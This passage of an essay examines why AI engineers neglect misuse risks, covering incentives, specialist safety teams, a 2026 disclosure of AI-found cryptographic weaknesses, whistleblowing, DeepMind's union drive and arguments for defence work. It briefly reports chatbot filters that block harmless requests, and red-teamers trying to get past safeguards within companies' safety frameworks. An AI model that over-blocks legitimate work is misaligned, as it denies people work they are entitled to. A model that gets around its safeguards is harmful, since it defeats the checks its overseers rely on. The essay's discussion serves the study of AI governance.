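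IEEE Spectrum published a list of proposals by Righetti and Boulanin that includes the last three remedies in the table. Journals and conferences could make risk assessment part of peer review, especially for high-risk work. This would help when researchers are racing to publish, because rivals who submit to the same conference would have to spend the same two weeks. But reviewers get little credit for such work and will probably accept a vague assessment.

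Funders can act earlier, before the researcher has written any code and while the plan is still easy to change. They can also pay for the time a misuse assessment takes. A grant that includes two weeks for one shifts most of the burden from the researcher to the funder, who is supposed to care about the whole 100 weeks.

Awards look weak in the table because few people win them, but they may work better as part of a separate conference track. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports an October 2024 survey of researchers who build software that writes text. One suggestion was a track for dual use and other ethical issues, with its papers eligible for awards. A careful assessment published in that track would count toward promotion even if it won no award, because promotion committees already count publications.

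The same survey suggests that it may be hard to get researchers' attention. It took five to ten minutes, and 23 of the 400 to 500 people on the mailing list replied. Two of them saw no point in it, and one compared the question to asking about the dangers of matches, hammers and kitchen sinks. Those who did not reply may have been busy, bored or happy with things as they were. Respondents also pointed out that researchers in companies may have no ethics board to consult, so a conference that required a board's approval would be harder on them than on academics.

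Another approach takes the decision away from the individual. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required a short impact assessment at the start of every project. If it showed a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Only the riskier projects go through this more demanding review, and nobody has to use up goodwill by asking for a check. The interviewees mostly liked this arrangement.

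### From fairness to security

Nearly all the company studies concern fairness, privacy and transparency. Applying their findings to international security is an inference that could be wrong in either direction.

The incentives may be weaker for security. An unfair product often harms the company's own users, who can complain or leave, while the victims of a weaponised drone are usually in another country and have never heard of the company. An engineer who prevents the second kind of harm is therefore likely to receive a smaller share of the benefit. Safeguards against misuse also have drawbacks that users notice. Boulanin and colleagues report that chatbot filters commonly block harmless requests and can slow down answers, which hurts the metrics companies use to judge product teams.

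However, the largest AI companies already treat misuse as a priority and pay people to look for it. A company whose model was used to attack a foreign government would face far worse publicity than one whose model ranked job applicants unfairly. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied responsible AI work at the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The view is therefore better supported for universities and small firms, where SIPRI asked about security directly, although SIPRI's evidence is anecdotal.

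No published study appears to have tested the view directly, by changing what practitioners gain from checking for security risks and seeing whether they check more. Even on responsible AI in general, Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 studies. A research funder could run such a test fairly cheaply. It could pay a random half of its robotics grant-holders to spend two weeks assessing how their work could be misused, give the other half the same money without conditions, and then compare what the two groups released and how they released it. If the first group produced careful assessments and changed its releases, rewards would seem to matter a great deal. If its assessments were poor, the researchers may not have known how to do the work, and training would look more important.

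## The view that security belongs to specialists

Training and rewards would matter less if judging security risks were a job only for specialists. On this view, an ordinary engineer who leaves those risks to better-informed colleagues is behaving properly, like one who leaves contracts to the company's lawyers. Few people argue for this view at length, but large AI companies organise their work as if it were true. They employ teams to test models for dangerous abilities, watch for misuse and advise on releases, and they assess most other staff on other things.

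The view also addresses the problem of incentives. Specialists are paid to do security checks, so spending two weeks on one doesn't take them away from other work that their managers will judge them on.

### Why an engineer might be the wrong judge

Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a biological weapon requires knowing which steps real attackers fail at, and few software engineers know this. An engineer who goes by instinct may raise the alarm over textbook information and miss a dull-looking answer that solves a hard practical problem.

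Even confirming a danger can take an expert. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, that its researchers had found with an AI model. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check some attacks by running the code, but that subtler ones are harder to confirm. Even when a computer has checked a proof, it often takes a human expert to see whether the statement it proves is the right one.

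Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. An engineer can't tell whether a model would give a foreign army anything new without knowing what that army can already do, and governments classify much of what they know about this. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes and intercepts communications. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for such dangers and to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

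Discussing a danger widely can spread the knowledge needed to cause harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows how to carry out an attack has a 0.1% chance of leaking the method each year, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 1%. If 1,000 know, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company that invited all its engineers to debate the details would run a large risk to collect opinions it might not need.

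These are good reasons to keep the details of an attack among a few people, but not for everyone else to stop asking questions. A roboticist doesn't need a security clearance to consider whether an army would want a swarm algorithm. The roboticist can also ask a specialist without learning how to attack anything, and the specialist may never hear of the algorithm otherwise.

### How large companies divide the work

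A safety framework divides the work in advance. Specialists describe a threshold for each AI ability that would worry them, typically helping with biological or chemical weapons, helping with large cyberattacks, and speeding up AI's own development. When a new model is nearly ready, an evaluation team tests how close it comes to each threshold. Red-teamers try to get dangerous help out of it, and the company may bring in outside experts on subjects its own staff do not know. Other engineers build safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, and the red-teamers try to get past them.

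Managers then decide whether to release the model, and to whom. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company still planned to release the model broadly, but would limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. An engineer who had worked on the model's speed could probably have added little to that judgement. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. Specialists can measure what a model can do, but the people who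 use those results to decide on a launch also have commercial concerns.

The ordinary engineer's duties still include following the rules on who may have access to an unreleased model, and not weakening a safeguard to make a product faster. Telling the specialists about anything odd is also a duty, and may matter most, because evaluators mainly test for the abilities they have listed. Suppose an engineer who works on satellite images notices that a model has become very good at finding mobile missile launchers. The usual thresholds do not cover this ability, despite the fear that better tracking could undermine nuclear deterrence. If the engineer has learned that security is another department's concern, the specialists may not find out until after the release.

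Outsiders have trouble judging how well the specialists do their job. Boulanin and colleagues found that companies with the most advanced models routinely take steps against misuse, but that their efforts are inconsistent and their openness about their methods varies. They recommend that companies create safer conditions for independent evaluators to examine the models. Responsible AI teams are also often short of staff, so they may be unable to keep up.

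### A separate career

A career path has developed for these specialists. Newcomers often begin with a fellowship. MATS, a research programme in Berkeley, California, pairs trainees with established safety researchers, while the Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in US government offices and think tanks. Some then join safety or security teams at AI companies, and others go to non-profits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Governments also hire specialists, at bodies such as what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

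People considering this career disagree about whether to join a company that builds the most advanced models. A specialist inside one can examine models before the public sees them and may be able to stop a bad release. But good safety staff make a company more attractive to customers and recruits, which may help it advance faster. Employees whose savings are in the company's shares may also adopt its views. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, has told readers that the answer depends heavily on the role, and that jobs which mainly make models more capable may do harm.

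A specialist career path rewards security work with pay, promotion and the respect of colleagues, which it doesn't get in an ordinary product team. But it may also draw the people most concerned about security out of those teams. If five of the 100 engineers on a product care about security and all five move to the security department, the company gains five specialists, but the other 95 engineers no longer work with anyone who raises the subject in meetings. Newcomers who learn from those 95 what the job involves will probably conclude that security is not part of it.

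### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a strong case for leaving security to specialists. Banks, governments and almost everyone with a phone rely on cryptography, so a practical way to break it would be valuable to a hostile state. Few people can judge such a discovery, and a full description would help others repeat it.

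In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had been testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to VandeHei, the labs reported their progress to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Private conversations with the government had been going on since the summer, and the matter stayed secret for months.

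The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used, and the exact dates of their discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They told the public that the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards, and that both companies would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Anthropic had been much more open in July about its earlier findings, which affected no system in use. Publishing less when the danger is greater is a sensible policy, and a company needs experts to apply it.

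The secrecy also kept out many people who were experts themselves. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that, as rumours spread in late November, outside cryptographers set up a group to assess such discoveries. Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, admitted in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) to having "no inside knowledge—annoyingly!"

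*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) gave the most detailed criticism. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, understood that those who knew the facts had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke out. Everyone else had to work from hints, which might be wrong. He feared that frightened organisations would rush to replace their encryption, at great expense, and that botched upgrades would take important systems down. He recommended that officials brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that the government speak through NIST, the civilian standards agency, instead of the NSA.

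*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepted careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser also doubted that anyone could contain mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories.

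By then the government was doing more than asking for discretion. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months. The other warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees what. The NSA disputed the reports, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

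Government specialists can make mistakes and have interests of their own. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, describes the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The chip would have encrypted communications while letting government agencies hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken cryptography, which included influencing a public standard. NIST then withdrew the affected algorithm.

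The critics mostly accept that this is a matter for experts, but object to a few companies and one spy agency choosing which experts take part. The affair supports keeping an attack's details from the average engineer at Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence on whether that engineer should think about security at all. The researchers found these weaknesses because the companies test models for cryptographic ability before release, but such testing will miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

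### When each developer builds one part

Dividing the work also makes it easy for everyone to assume that somebody else has dealt with the danger. For a 2023 paper, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Engineers build most AI systems out of modules, pieces of software written by other people that they can use without knowing much about how they work. The interviewees often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they lacked the power or skill to answer them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws the lesson that people take responsibility for the component they control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

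A drone that can pick out a person and follow them may run software from several developers. One can say that the recognition software finds lost hikers, another that the tracking code films cyclists, and a third that the autopilot only flies where someone tells it to. Each is right about their own part, but someone else can combine the parts into a weapon that none of them intended.

Other research describes a similar pattern. *No One to Blame* (2026) explains how responsibility shared by several teams or levels of management can become so diluted that no single person is answerable for the result. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which organisations that share the work can each plausibly blame another. The developers Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed put the main responsibility on the user, even when they otherwise took their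 own responsibilities seriously.

A specialist could reply that this is an argument for more specialists. The author of one module cannot foresee every use of it, and requiring every author to try would mostly produce worthless paperwork. It would be better for an expert team to examine the finished system, where the danger is easier to see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That principle would suit the specialist's reply, since the author of a small module would bear little responsibility under it.

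The view that security belongs to specialists is reasonable within a single company, whose security team can examine the whole product before release, but it is much less convincing when the parts come from different organisations. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why the final user of a system may be unaware of its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way the parts interact and appear only in use. A team of specialists at the end of the chain would also face the first two problems, so it would still depend on suppliers to notice dangers and pass them on.

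With open-source code, there may be no team of security specialists. The person who builds a module into a finished system may intend to misuse it, so the module's author may have been the last person with both a reason to worry about misuse and the power to do something about it.

### Firms with no specialists to ask

The small firms that SIPRI consulted lack the staff for this division of labour. One full-time security specialist is 0.1% of the staff at a company of 1,000, but 10% at a company of ten. The smaller company is unlikely to hire one, whatever the law requires it to assess.

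Small firms could share specialists instead. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that small firms make more use of free online resources and ask outside organisations to help assess their models. They also suggest that governments provide resources and build facilities for independent testing. A specialist who split a 50-week year among 50 firms would have one week for each. That might be enough to examine a new product before launch, but not to track who buys it and what they do with it.

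A small firm that builds on a large company's model gets some protection from that company's safeguards. But the large company's specialists tested a general-purpose model, and they may not know that a customer has since connected it to a fleet of drones.

Relying on large companies can also leave small firms worse off. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) describes restrictions on cryptographic research that Anthropic announced in early December for all its customers, including those in its verification programme for cybersecurity work. The company expected the restrictions to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but conceded that they might block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, suspects that companies like Google and Oracle will negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent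 researchers will have to do without them. A start-up that designs secure messaging software without its own security team would then also lack the best tool for finding its mistakes.

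## The view that practitioners see the risks but cannot afford to speak

An engineer may know how someone could misuse a product, accept that the problem is partly their responsibility, and still say nothing because they could lose their job. On this view, practitioners lack power. More training would only help them better understand dangers they already keep quiet about, and promotion credit for careful checks would matter little to someone who expects to lose their job before the next review.

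On this view, the engineer has already found the problem, and the trouble starts when they tell a manager who doesn't want to hear it. In the explanation based on incentives, by contrast, the engineer skips a check because nobody rewards it. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) argues that ethics programmes put too much effort into helping engineers spot problems and too little into giving them the power to fix them.

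### What worried software engineers

Widder and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. They left "ethics" undefined so people could bring up whatever bothered them. They surveyed 115 people over 87 days in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. Respondents had been writing code for 17 years on average, and most lived in North America or Europe. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. Most were contractors or worked for firms that sell to other businesses or are outside the technology industry.

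Military use was the most common concern. Seventeen people raised it, compared with 14 for privacy, 13 for advertising and 11 for surveillance. Five of the 17 had worked on software that lets drones navigate by themselves. Others had written simulations for training American soldiers, or a platform their employer used in defence contracts. Most feared that their code would help injure or kill someone.

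These engineers had noticed a security risk without a course or checklist. But Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, and they warn that their results can't show how common any concern is. An engineer who had never thought about military use of their work had little reason to respond. Most of the military examples also had an obvious link to the armed forces, so the study is better evidence about known defence work than about civilian work that someone might divert to military use.

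A later survey suggests that many developers have misgivings about their work but carry on anyway. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. Some may be afraid to speak up, but others may like their jobs or think the harm is too small to fight over.

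### Which objections succeed

Widder and colleagues sort concerns by how much of the business they challenge. Concerns about bugs challenge the least. For example, an engineer who worked on simulations of construction cranes reported a possible safety problem, and the company immediately investigated and found a data-entry error. Several cranes had recently been in well-publicised accidents, so everyone wanted the simulations to be right.

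Objections to a feature met more resistance. One engineer's boss wanted an app to track employees' locations at all times, even though most had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested turning off the tracking whenever someone left the work site. The manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's movements, but refused to approve the change because it was too much work. Another engineer warned that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some people flood insurance. The client said she didn't care, and the engineer's manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work.

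The most far-reaching objections are to a company's entire business. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising one, because it would amount to asking the founders to close the company.

Security concerns can fall anywhere on this scale. Few managers would punish an engineer for reporting that a drone's navigation sometimes fails, but an engineer who objects to selling a working drone to an army is asking the company to give up a sale. Fear therefore explains silence about customers better than it explains silence about defects.

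One case in the study comes close to the problem of diverted civilian work. A machine-learning researcher had to build software that identifies the person in a photograph, and expected border guards and police to use it in ways he thought wrong. He persuaded his managers to build a narrower tool that checks whether two photographs show the same person, by arguing that the team didn't have enough staff for the harder project. This argument spared him a confrontation, but it gave the company no reason to refuse the original project once it had hired more people.

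Other engineers did the work badly on purpose, asked for another project or resigned. One worked at a company that did not require anyone to work on military software. Another, who worked on hospital software, refused to release a rushed update and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered. One company replaced an engineer who resigned, while a client cancelled another project after its engineer left. These engineers had some power, but it depended on how hard they were to replace.

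### What speaking can cost

The most obvious risk of speaking out is dismissal. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) cites Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, as perhaps the best-known example. Google fired her in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental impact and biases of ever larger language models. Her paper was not about war, but colleagues with other objections could still infer that they might be fired for raising them.

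How much a dismissal hurts depends on a person's finances. Engineers told Widder and colleagues that children, debts and medical conditions made it harder to act, while savings made it easier. One felt free to act after receiving life-insurance money from his father's death. Highly paid employees have savings, but they may also have more to lose. Steinhorn (2026) notes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that technology jobs often come with stock options, which let employees buy company shares at a set price. If the options take effect only after several years of service, anyone who leaves before then loses them.

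Immigrants may also need the job to stay in the country. An interviewee explained that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's stay in the United States to a job, have very little time to find a new employer before they must leave. Suppose two engineers each face a 5% chance of dismissal for objecting to a contract. One would find an equally good job after 10 weeks, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 10, or half a week's pay. The other would have to leave the country and lose the equivalent of 200 weeks' pay, so the expected loss is 10 weeks' pay. The first might therefore object while the second, who has the same opinion of the contract, stays silent.

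Reputation can matter even to someone with a secure contract. After one engineer raised a concern about an aid project, a director told him that he couldn't fire him, but that the engineer's career in the aid sector was more or less over. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a researcher at one of them might have similar worries about references.

Some deterrents come from the employment contract. A non-disparagement clause exposes a critic to a lawsuit, sometimes long after they have left. Non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a time, make it less attractive to resign. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* relays accounts from former employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that six-month restrictions were common and that some senior researchers had restrictions of a year. The company keeps paying them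 during that time, so they mainly lose a year of work in a field that changes every few months.

Concerns about their work also put some practitioners under strain. One engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues was so distressed by an assignment that he vomited in the car park before work. Another spent weeks in bed with depression after his objections failed. Some found it harder to object because their boss was friendly. A law against retaliation would do little for them, because they were reluctant to upset someone they liked.

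### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, she knew nothing at the time about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. Google has said the contract is not aimed at sensitive military work on weapons or intelligence. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israel's defence ministry had access to Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects.

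Liguori learned more about the project while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked how they could talk about AI for good and never mention Nimbus. She asked to discuss it at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles on internal channels. She said that posts containing the word "genocide" were removed under a rule against aggressive language.

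Liguori and hundreds of colleagues petitioned against Google's contract with the Pentagon, but Google signed it in April 2026. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori stopped work the next day, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October and published her letter.

Liguori objected to what the rest of the company was selling, and came to describe her own work on the grid as the "nice face of the devil". A misuse assessment of her project would probably have found little wrong with it, and checking each engineer's code more thoroughly would not have addressed her objection.

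She told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but not to sue her. Her contract barred her for life from criticising the company, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth about $3.5 trillion. After looking into it, she concluded that no other leading AI company had a clause as restrictive.

Other employees were also afraid to speak. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) reproduces a post by the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, who wrote that staff were scared to discuss AI safety or military uses because of their contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) reports that a DeepMind employee who talked to the technology magazine WIRED asked to remain anonymous for fear of a backlash. People who fear speaking are the least likely to appear in news reports, so there may be many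 more of them.

In April, Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider had defended the company's government work. She said Google was proud to support national security and that it opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. She was answering critics of the contract, but did not say whether employees could criticize it too.

About two weeks after Liguori resigned, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google also dropped the restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. According to Steinhorn, the company was considering changing those contracts too by 1 December.

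A promise not to enforce a clause protects employees less than removing the clause would, because a researcher who plans to stay another five years has to trust future executives to keep the promise. The promise also covers only people who have left, so it doesn't help an employee who wants to criticise a contract and keep their job.

Still, Liguori broke the clause in public, and Google gave way. She told Ette Media that the boundaries people imagine differ from the real ones. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), a study based on interviews with 40 developers, reports something similar. The developers had some authority to intervene in their systems for ethical reasons, but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were already making. Some practitioners may therefore have more power than they think, and their fear may come partly from not knowing this. Liguori's case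 may not generalise, though, because she had already decided to leave, and it attracted so much attention that a lawsuit would have embarrassed Google. An engineer who needed the salary and whose complaint attracted less attention might face a greater risk.

### Confidentiality and internal channels

Companies can reply that they have good reasons to control what employees say. A researcher who describes an unreleased model's abilities may help a competitor or an attacker, and even a well-meant warning about a cryptographic weakness could reveal where to look for it. A worried employee can go to a manager or an ethics team, who know the facts and can keep them secret.

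This is a good argument for confidentiality clauses, which cover secrets, but a poor one for non-disparagement clauses, which also cover opinions about public information. Newspapers, for example, had been writing about Nimbus for years before Liguori criticised it. Google was willing to hire new researchers without the restriction, so it evidently does not consider a lifelong ban essential. A company might still worry that former staff will misdescribe projects they only half understood, and that it can't correct them without disclosing secrets.

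The argument about internal channels is harder to judge. Channels worked for the engineers who reported the crane problem and refused the hospital update, and in both cases the complaint was that a product might fail. Liguori tried a letter, a meeting, internal posts and a petition, and none changed the contracts. Another researcher, Alex Turner, wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* about defying the company without winning.

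Google could fairly answer that an employee who loses an argument has not been silenced. Its leaders knew about the objections when they signed the contract, and they were entitled to sign it. But a senior manager also kept the subject off a team meeting's agenda, and the company deleted some of the posts. Colleagues who might have agreed with Liguori therefore had fewer chances to find that out, and people who believe they are alone will probably be more afraid to speak.

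Whether practitioners use a channel for raising concerns also depends on who receives them. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Critics fear the team will lose some of its independence, access to the work and ability to detect threats. The move might give the team more influence with senior executives, but a researcher with a half-formed worry about a model is less likely to mention it to someone in another department than to a colleague down the corridor.

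### What whistleblower protection can reach

If practitioners stay silent because they fear punishment, whistleblower protection is an obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on whom the law covers, what they may report and whom they may tell.

Many of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed were contractors. If a law protects only employees, a client can drop a contractor who complains and hire another. A law that covers only staff whose job is to assess risks would suit a company where specialists do all the security work, but it would not protect an engineer who notices by chance that a model has learned to find missile launchers.

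A bigger obstacle is that military use of AI is often lawful, and Google's contract with the Pentagon is for lawful purposes. A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would not protect someone who merely thinks the contract is wrong. A law that also covers serious dangers might, but only if "danger" includes harm that a system does when it works as its customer intends. An engineer who finds that a targeting system confuses ambulances with military trucks would have a stronger claim to protection than one who objects to targeting systems altogether.

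Whistleblower protection fits concerns about concealed dangers, broken rules and misuse better than it fits moral objections to a customer. A law that protected both would be difficult to write, because governments are unlikely to stop companies from disciplining staff who campaign against the government's own lawful contracts, and many voters would side with the government.

The choice of audience also matters, because a law that protects reports to a regulator may not protect press interviews, even when the information is the same. One engineer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed suspected that a client would have to break the rules and collected documents to take to the FBI, but never went. Liguori published a letter and talked to journalists.

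Even a well-written whistleblower law usually helps only after the employer has retaliated. The engineer then has to show that the employer acted because of the complaint, which is easier for a dismissal than for a bad reference or a missed promotion. An engineer on a visa may have to leave the country before a court reaches a decision.

### The union drive at DeepMind

A union can protect people whom a whistleblower law would miss, because its members can bargain over work that is legal. A union also makes it harder to single anyone out. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) examined 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and argued that employees acting together can counterbalance the corporate drive for growth and profit. Yet only two participants in the study by Widder and colleagues brought up unions, and one of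 them had tried to organise colleagues single-handedly. According to Steinhorn, 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs in the United States belong to a union, compared with 10% of workers in other fields.

The campaign at DeepMind's London office began in February 2025, when Alphabet removed a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. One employee told WIRED that the company had made "a big deal" of its principles when they joined. In May 2026, staff asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite as their joint representatives.

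The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* reported that DeepMind's British staff had voted 98% in favour of a union. But Fortune (2026) found that employees in general had not voted, and Google said the same. So the figure presumably comes from a vote among people who had already joined the union, who would be expected to support it.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks left staff feeling that the company was not taking them seriously. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot, whose result would bind Google.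 Google says it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to decide for themselves.

As of 1 December the ballot had not taken place, and nobody had announced a date. Fortune and Bot Mutiny report that the union would represent about 1,000 people, while Steinhorn reports 1,200. The figures may differ because Bot Mutiny's covers staff in product-focused roles and Steinhorn's appears to cover the whole London office. The organisers hope that more than half the staff will vote and that most of those will vote yes. Just over 300 yes votes would meet both goals if 1,200 people are eligible, or just over 250 if 1,000 are.

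The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that would let armies automate killing or governments carry out indiscriminate surveillance. An engineer could then turn down a project without losing their salary. One company in the study by Widder and colleagues already had such a rule for military software, so the demand is not impossible to meet. But an engineer in the same study who moved to another project said he hadn't stopped the old one. If enough other people are willing to do the work, a right to refuse protects the objectors but does little to protect the people the technology might harm.

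For that reason, the organisers also want Google to withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces and set up an independent ethics body. Google's lawyers argue that a union may negotiate over things like holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company accepts or which technologies staff work on. If the lawyers are right, staff could win the ballot and still have no legal right to bargain over the issue that made them want a union.

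They would keep some informal power, because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them. A new British law has also made it easier for unions to recruit by giving them a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google will admit a third union, Prospect, to its offices. But employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to organise now, before companies could claim that AI can do the researchers' jobs as well.

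## The view that defence work is the responsible choice

The DeepMind organisers want engineers to be free to refuse military work. Other technologists think that engineers who refuse it are neglecting security. They argue that a democracy that can't defend itself invites attack, so an engineer who cares about peace should help to arm it and leave decisions about force to the elected government. Ukraine is probably their best example. An engineer who withheld navigation software from Ukrainian drone pilots in 2022 would not have stopped the Russian invasion, and might have made it easier.

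If this view is right, an engineer who understands dual use, feels responsible for it and does not fear their boss can still make the world less safe by turning down a defence contract.

Alex Karp runs Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies. He wrote in 2020 that when a country asks people to put themselves in harm's way, technologists have "a duty to give them what they need to do their job". *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) quotes him alongside Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Brian Schimpf of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, complained in Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) that Silicon Valley somehow believed "the military shouldn’t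 have these technologies".

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has gone further, saying that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*. Karp has also appealed to the industry's self-interest, warning that companies which take away white-collar jobs and also fail the military can expect nationalisation (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*).

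Karp and Schimpf sell to the armed forces, so they would profit if more engineers agreed with them. Their argument could still be right, depending on whether rivals will build the technology anyway, whether refusal leaves the work to less careful people, and whether a private company may overrule an elected government.

### Whether rivals will build it anyway

In April 2026, YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) asked 1,120 Americans about a blunt version of the argument: someone will build AI weapons, so what matters is who builds them and why, and adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates". The poll also asked about the statement that free societies need hard power, which will be based on software in this century. About 35% agreed with this second statement, 26% disagreed, and 39% took neither side.

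Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, of whom 39% supported developing AI weapons. Support rose to 53% if another country was already building them.

Engineers in rival countries can each justify defence work by saying that the other side will build a weapon anyway, but their own work helps to make that true. Suppose two states have a 1% chance of war each year if neither has a new autonomous weapon, and a 3% chance if both do, because the weapons react faster than diplomats can. If only one state has the weapon, it will probably win any war. Each government therefore wants the weapon whatever the other does, and both end up with a 3% annual risk of war.

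*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives reasons to think the risk would rise. Weapons that use AI to choose targets may unintentionally escalate a conflict, fail in unfamiliar surroundings and weaken human oversight. The paper argues that these problems also threaten military effectiveness, so an army could be worse off with such a weapon even if its rival had none.

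Supporters of defence work can reply that engineers in one country cannot bring about mutual restraint by resigning. Mutual restraint requires an agreement between governments, and a government with no weapons to give up has little to bargain with. The paper itself calls for regulation based on how AI models actually behave, and people who have worked on military systems would be useful in writing it.

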